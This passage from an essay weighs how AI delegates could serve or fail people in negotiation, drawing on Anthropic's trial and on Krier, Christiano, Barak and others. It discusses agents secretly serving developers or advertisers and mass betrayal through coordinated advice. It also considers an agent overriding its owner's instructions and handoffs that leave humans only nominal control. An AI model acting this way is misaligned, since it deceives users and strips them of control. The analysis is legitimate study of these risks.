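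These estimates imply that if both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Most of what a person gains from a better agent therefore comes at the other party's expense, and disappears once the other party has one too. Everyone might end up paying for the best model just to avoid being at a disadvantage.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a woman's delegate makes ten purchases and ten sales a week at these prices, always against a stronger agent. She loses $24.50 on the purchases and $26.80 on the sales, or about $2,670 a year. If the people on the other side invested that money each year at 5%, they would have about $177,000 after 30 years. If the disadvantage were a tenth as large, they would have nearly $18,000.

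She would have little reason to investigate any one of these deals. If she spent ten minutes checking each, she would need over three hours a week to save at most $51. Switching to a better delegate would be much easier, but she would first have to know that hers was losing.

Real disadvantages could be smaller than those in second-hand bike sales, which leave unusual room for haggling, because most shops sell at fixed prices. They could also be larger if delegates negotiated wages, rents and insurance. If someone with a weaker delegate got a lower wage, the loss would grow over time, because she would have less to invest and less to spend on a better delegate the next year.

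### Who the delegate really works for

A very capable AI agent can still serve someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may also reflect. For example, an AI travel agent might choose a slightly worse hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that results will depend on how firms make money from agents and on whether an agent works within one platform or across several. It is harder for any one booking site to bias an agent that can search all of them.

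People already rely on doctors, lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do. Patients can change doctors, clients can sue for negligence, and professional bodies can take away a licence. Krier expects similar pressures to work on AI agents. The law would forbid an agent to commit crimes for anyone, companies would compete to offer the most useful agents within the law, and users would adjust their own agents. If people can switch agents with almost no effort or expense, Krier argues, they will quickly identify and abandon those that exploit them.

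The employees in Anthropic's trial would not have known to switch agents. But Anthropic detected the difference by running the same market several times and comparing 782 deals. A consumer group could run the same kind of test and publish the results, as others now test cars and washing machines, so that people wouldn't have to judge their agents themselves.

Public tests would work best for ordinary deals, which are common and easy to compare. They would be much less likely to catch a delegate that was loyal for years and then gave bad advice about a single law on the rights of AI systems. Human lawyers rarely get the chance to betray all their clients at once, but copies of one model could do so by giving millions of people bad advice on the same vote.

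Lawyers also generally cannot represent both sides of a dispute. In Anthropic's trial, every agent was a Claude model, so both sides of each negotiation relied on the same supplier. This probably did no harm when they were bargaining over ping-pong balls, but it would matter if a company supplied agents to both landlords and tenants and favoured whichever paid more. A law could require opposing sides to use different suppliers in important cases, provided that several companies sold equally good models.

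### Whether everyone can have a good one

Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is less reassuring for negotiation, because an agent's results depend on the other party, while a phone works just as well when someone else buys a better one. A company could also buy far more computing time for its agent than a tenant could, even if both used the same model.

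Krier suggests that governments could pay for basic agents, as they pay for public defenders, or give people vouchers for the agents they prefer. The law might also establish a "right to an agent". This seems well worth doing, since even a mediocre agent could help someone who would otherwise face an insurer's AI alone. But it would not close the gap if the voucher bought an agent equivalent to Claude Haiku and the insurer used one stronger than Claude Opus.

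The strongest models may not be for sale. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that AI companies are developing models some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. It is sensible to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but not releasing it also keeps it from tenants and voters, while the company that built it can still use it.

### Keeping aligned AI ahead

Giving everyone an excellent AI agent might not be enough if one unaligned AI could wreck the world. Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by having AI monitor other AI, argued in late 2026 that aligned systems must use their lead to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. This requirement is stricter than Christiano's. In the strategy-stealing argument, an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources should get about 1% of the influence. Barak's condition allows for the possibility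 that 1% is enough to release a pandemic.

A lead is useful only if aligned AI uses it to stop misaligned AI or to make the world harder to damage, for example by fixing software and stockpiling vaccines. If aligned systems reach a dangerous level of ability in January and misaligned ones are six months behind, the aligned systems have until July to do this. If AI progressed twice as fast, the same lead in ability would last only three months, but factories and vaccine trials would not necessarily speed up to match. This helps explain why Mowshowitz says the plan needs a limit on the rate of progress.

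Barak doesn't think the world is on course to succeed. His earlier post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), says that more capable models had also become better aligned by several measures, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's later post says that people will quickly lose control on the current path. A reply to Barak's post *Six thoughts on AI safety* adds that some detection would always be necessary if a small fraction of AI systems were misaligned.

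Barak's plan is still more promising than asking unaided people to police superintelligence. Defenders with 99% of the computing power could examine every important piece of software before attackers did. But they would also have to protect people's bodies, which they can't redesign overnight. How well AI delegates could protect people may therefore depend more on how vulnerable the world is to attack than on who has the most capable AI.

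### Owners who can still say what they want

A loyal agent has to find out what its owner wants. Anthropic's interviews took less than ten minutes, and one man's agent understood his taste extremely well but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard he already had.

Employees who told their agents to bargain hard also did not get significantly better prices than those who asked them to be nice. The agents could follow instructions. One haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to. In the MIT competition, instructions mattered a good deal, so this result may not hold elsewhere. Where it does, a person's choice of model would affect her results more than her instructions.

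Krier expects agents to learn people's preferences over many conversations and to change as those preferences change. This should prevent most duplicate snowboards, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when its owner is making a mistake. Suppose a man tells his agent to put all his savings into a company that an unaligned AI secretly controls. If the agent obeys, he loses to opponents who don't make such mistakes. If it refuses because it predicts that he would change his mind after enough thought, it might well be right, but he could no longer be sure of controlling his money.

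Christiano's flexible influence avoids part of this problem, because a delegate can protect a person's savings without deciding what the money is for. The delegate could warn the man, wait a week and then obey. But a week may be a long delay in business. John Schulman, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, argues in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people, which would create strong incentives to let AI systems make more of the decisions. Competition would then put disloyal delegates at a disadvantage, as Krier hopes, but it would do the same to loyal ones that paused to consult the people they act for.

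The owner could end up with mostly formal control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes an army of superintelligences in 2028 that obeys a human committee but in practice makes nearly all the most important decisions. A reader commenting on it asks about a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings, and suggests that this looks like handing over the decisions "in disguise". The president could ask a rival company's AI for a second briefing. He would have little to add when the two agreed, but a disagreement would at least show him which question to examine more closely.
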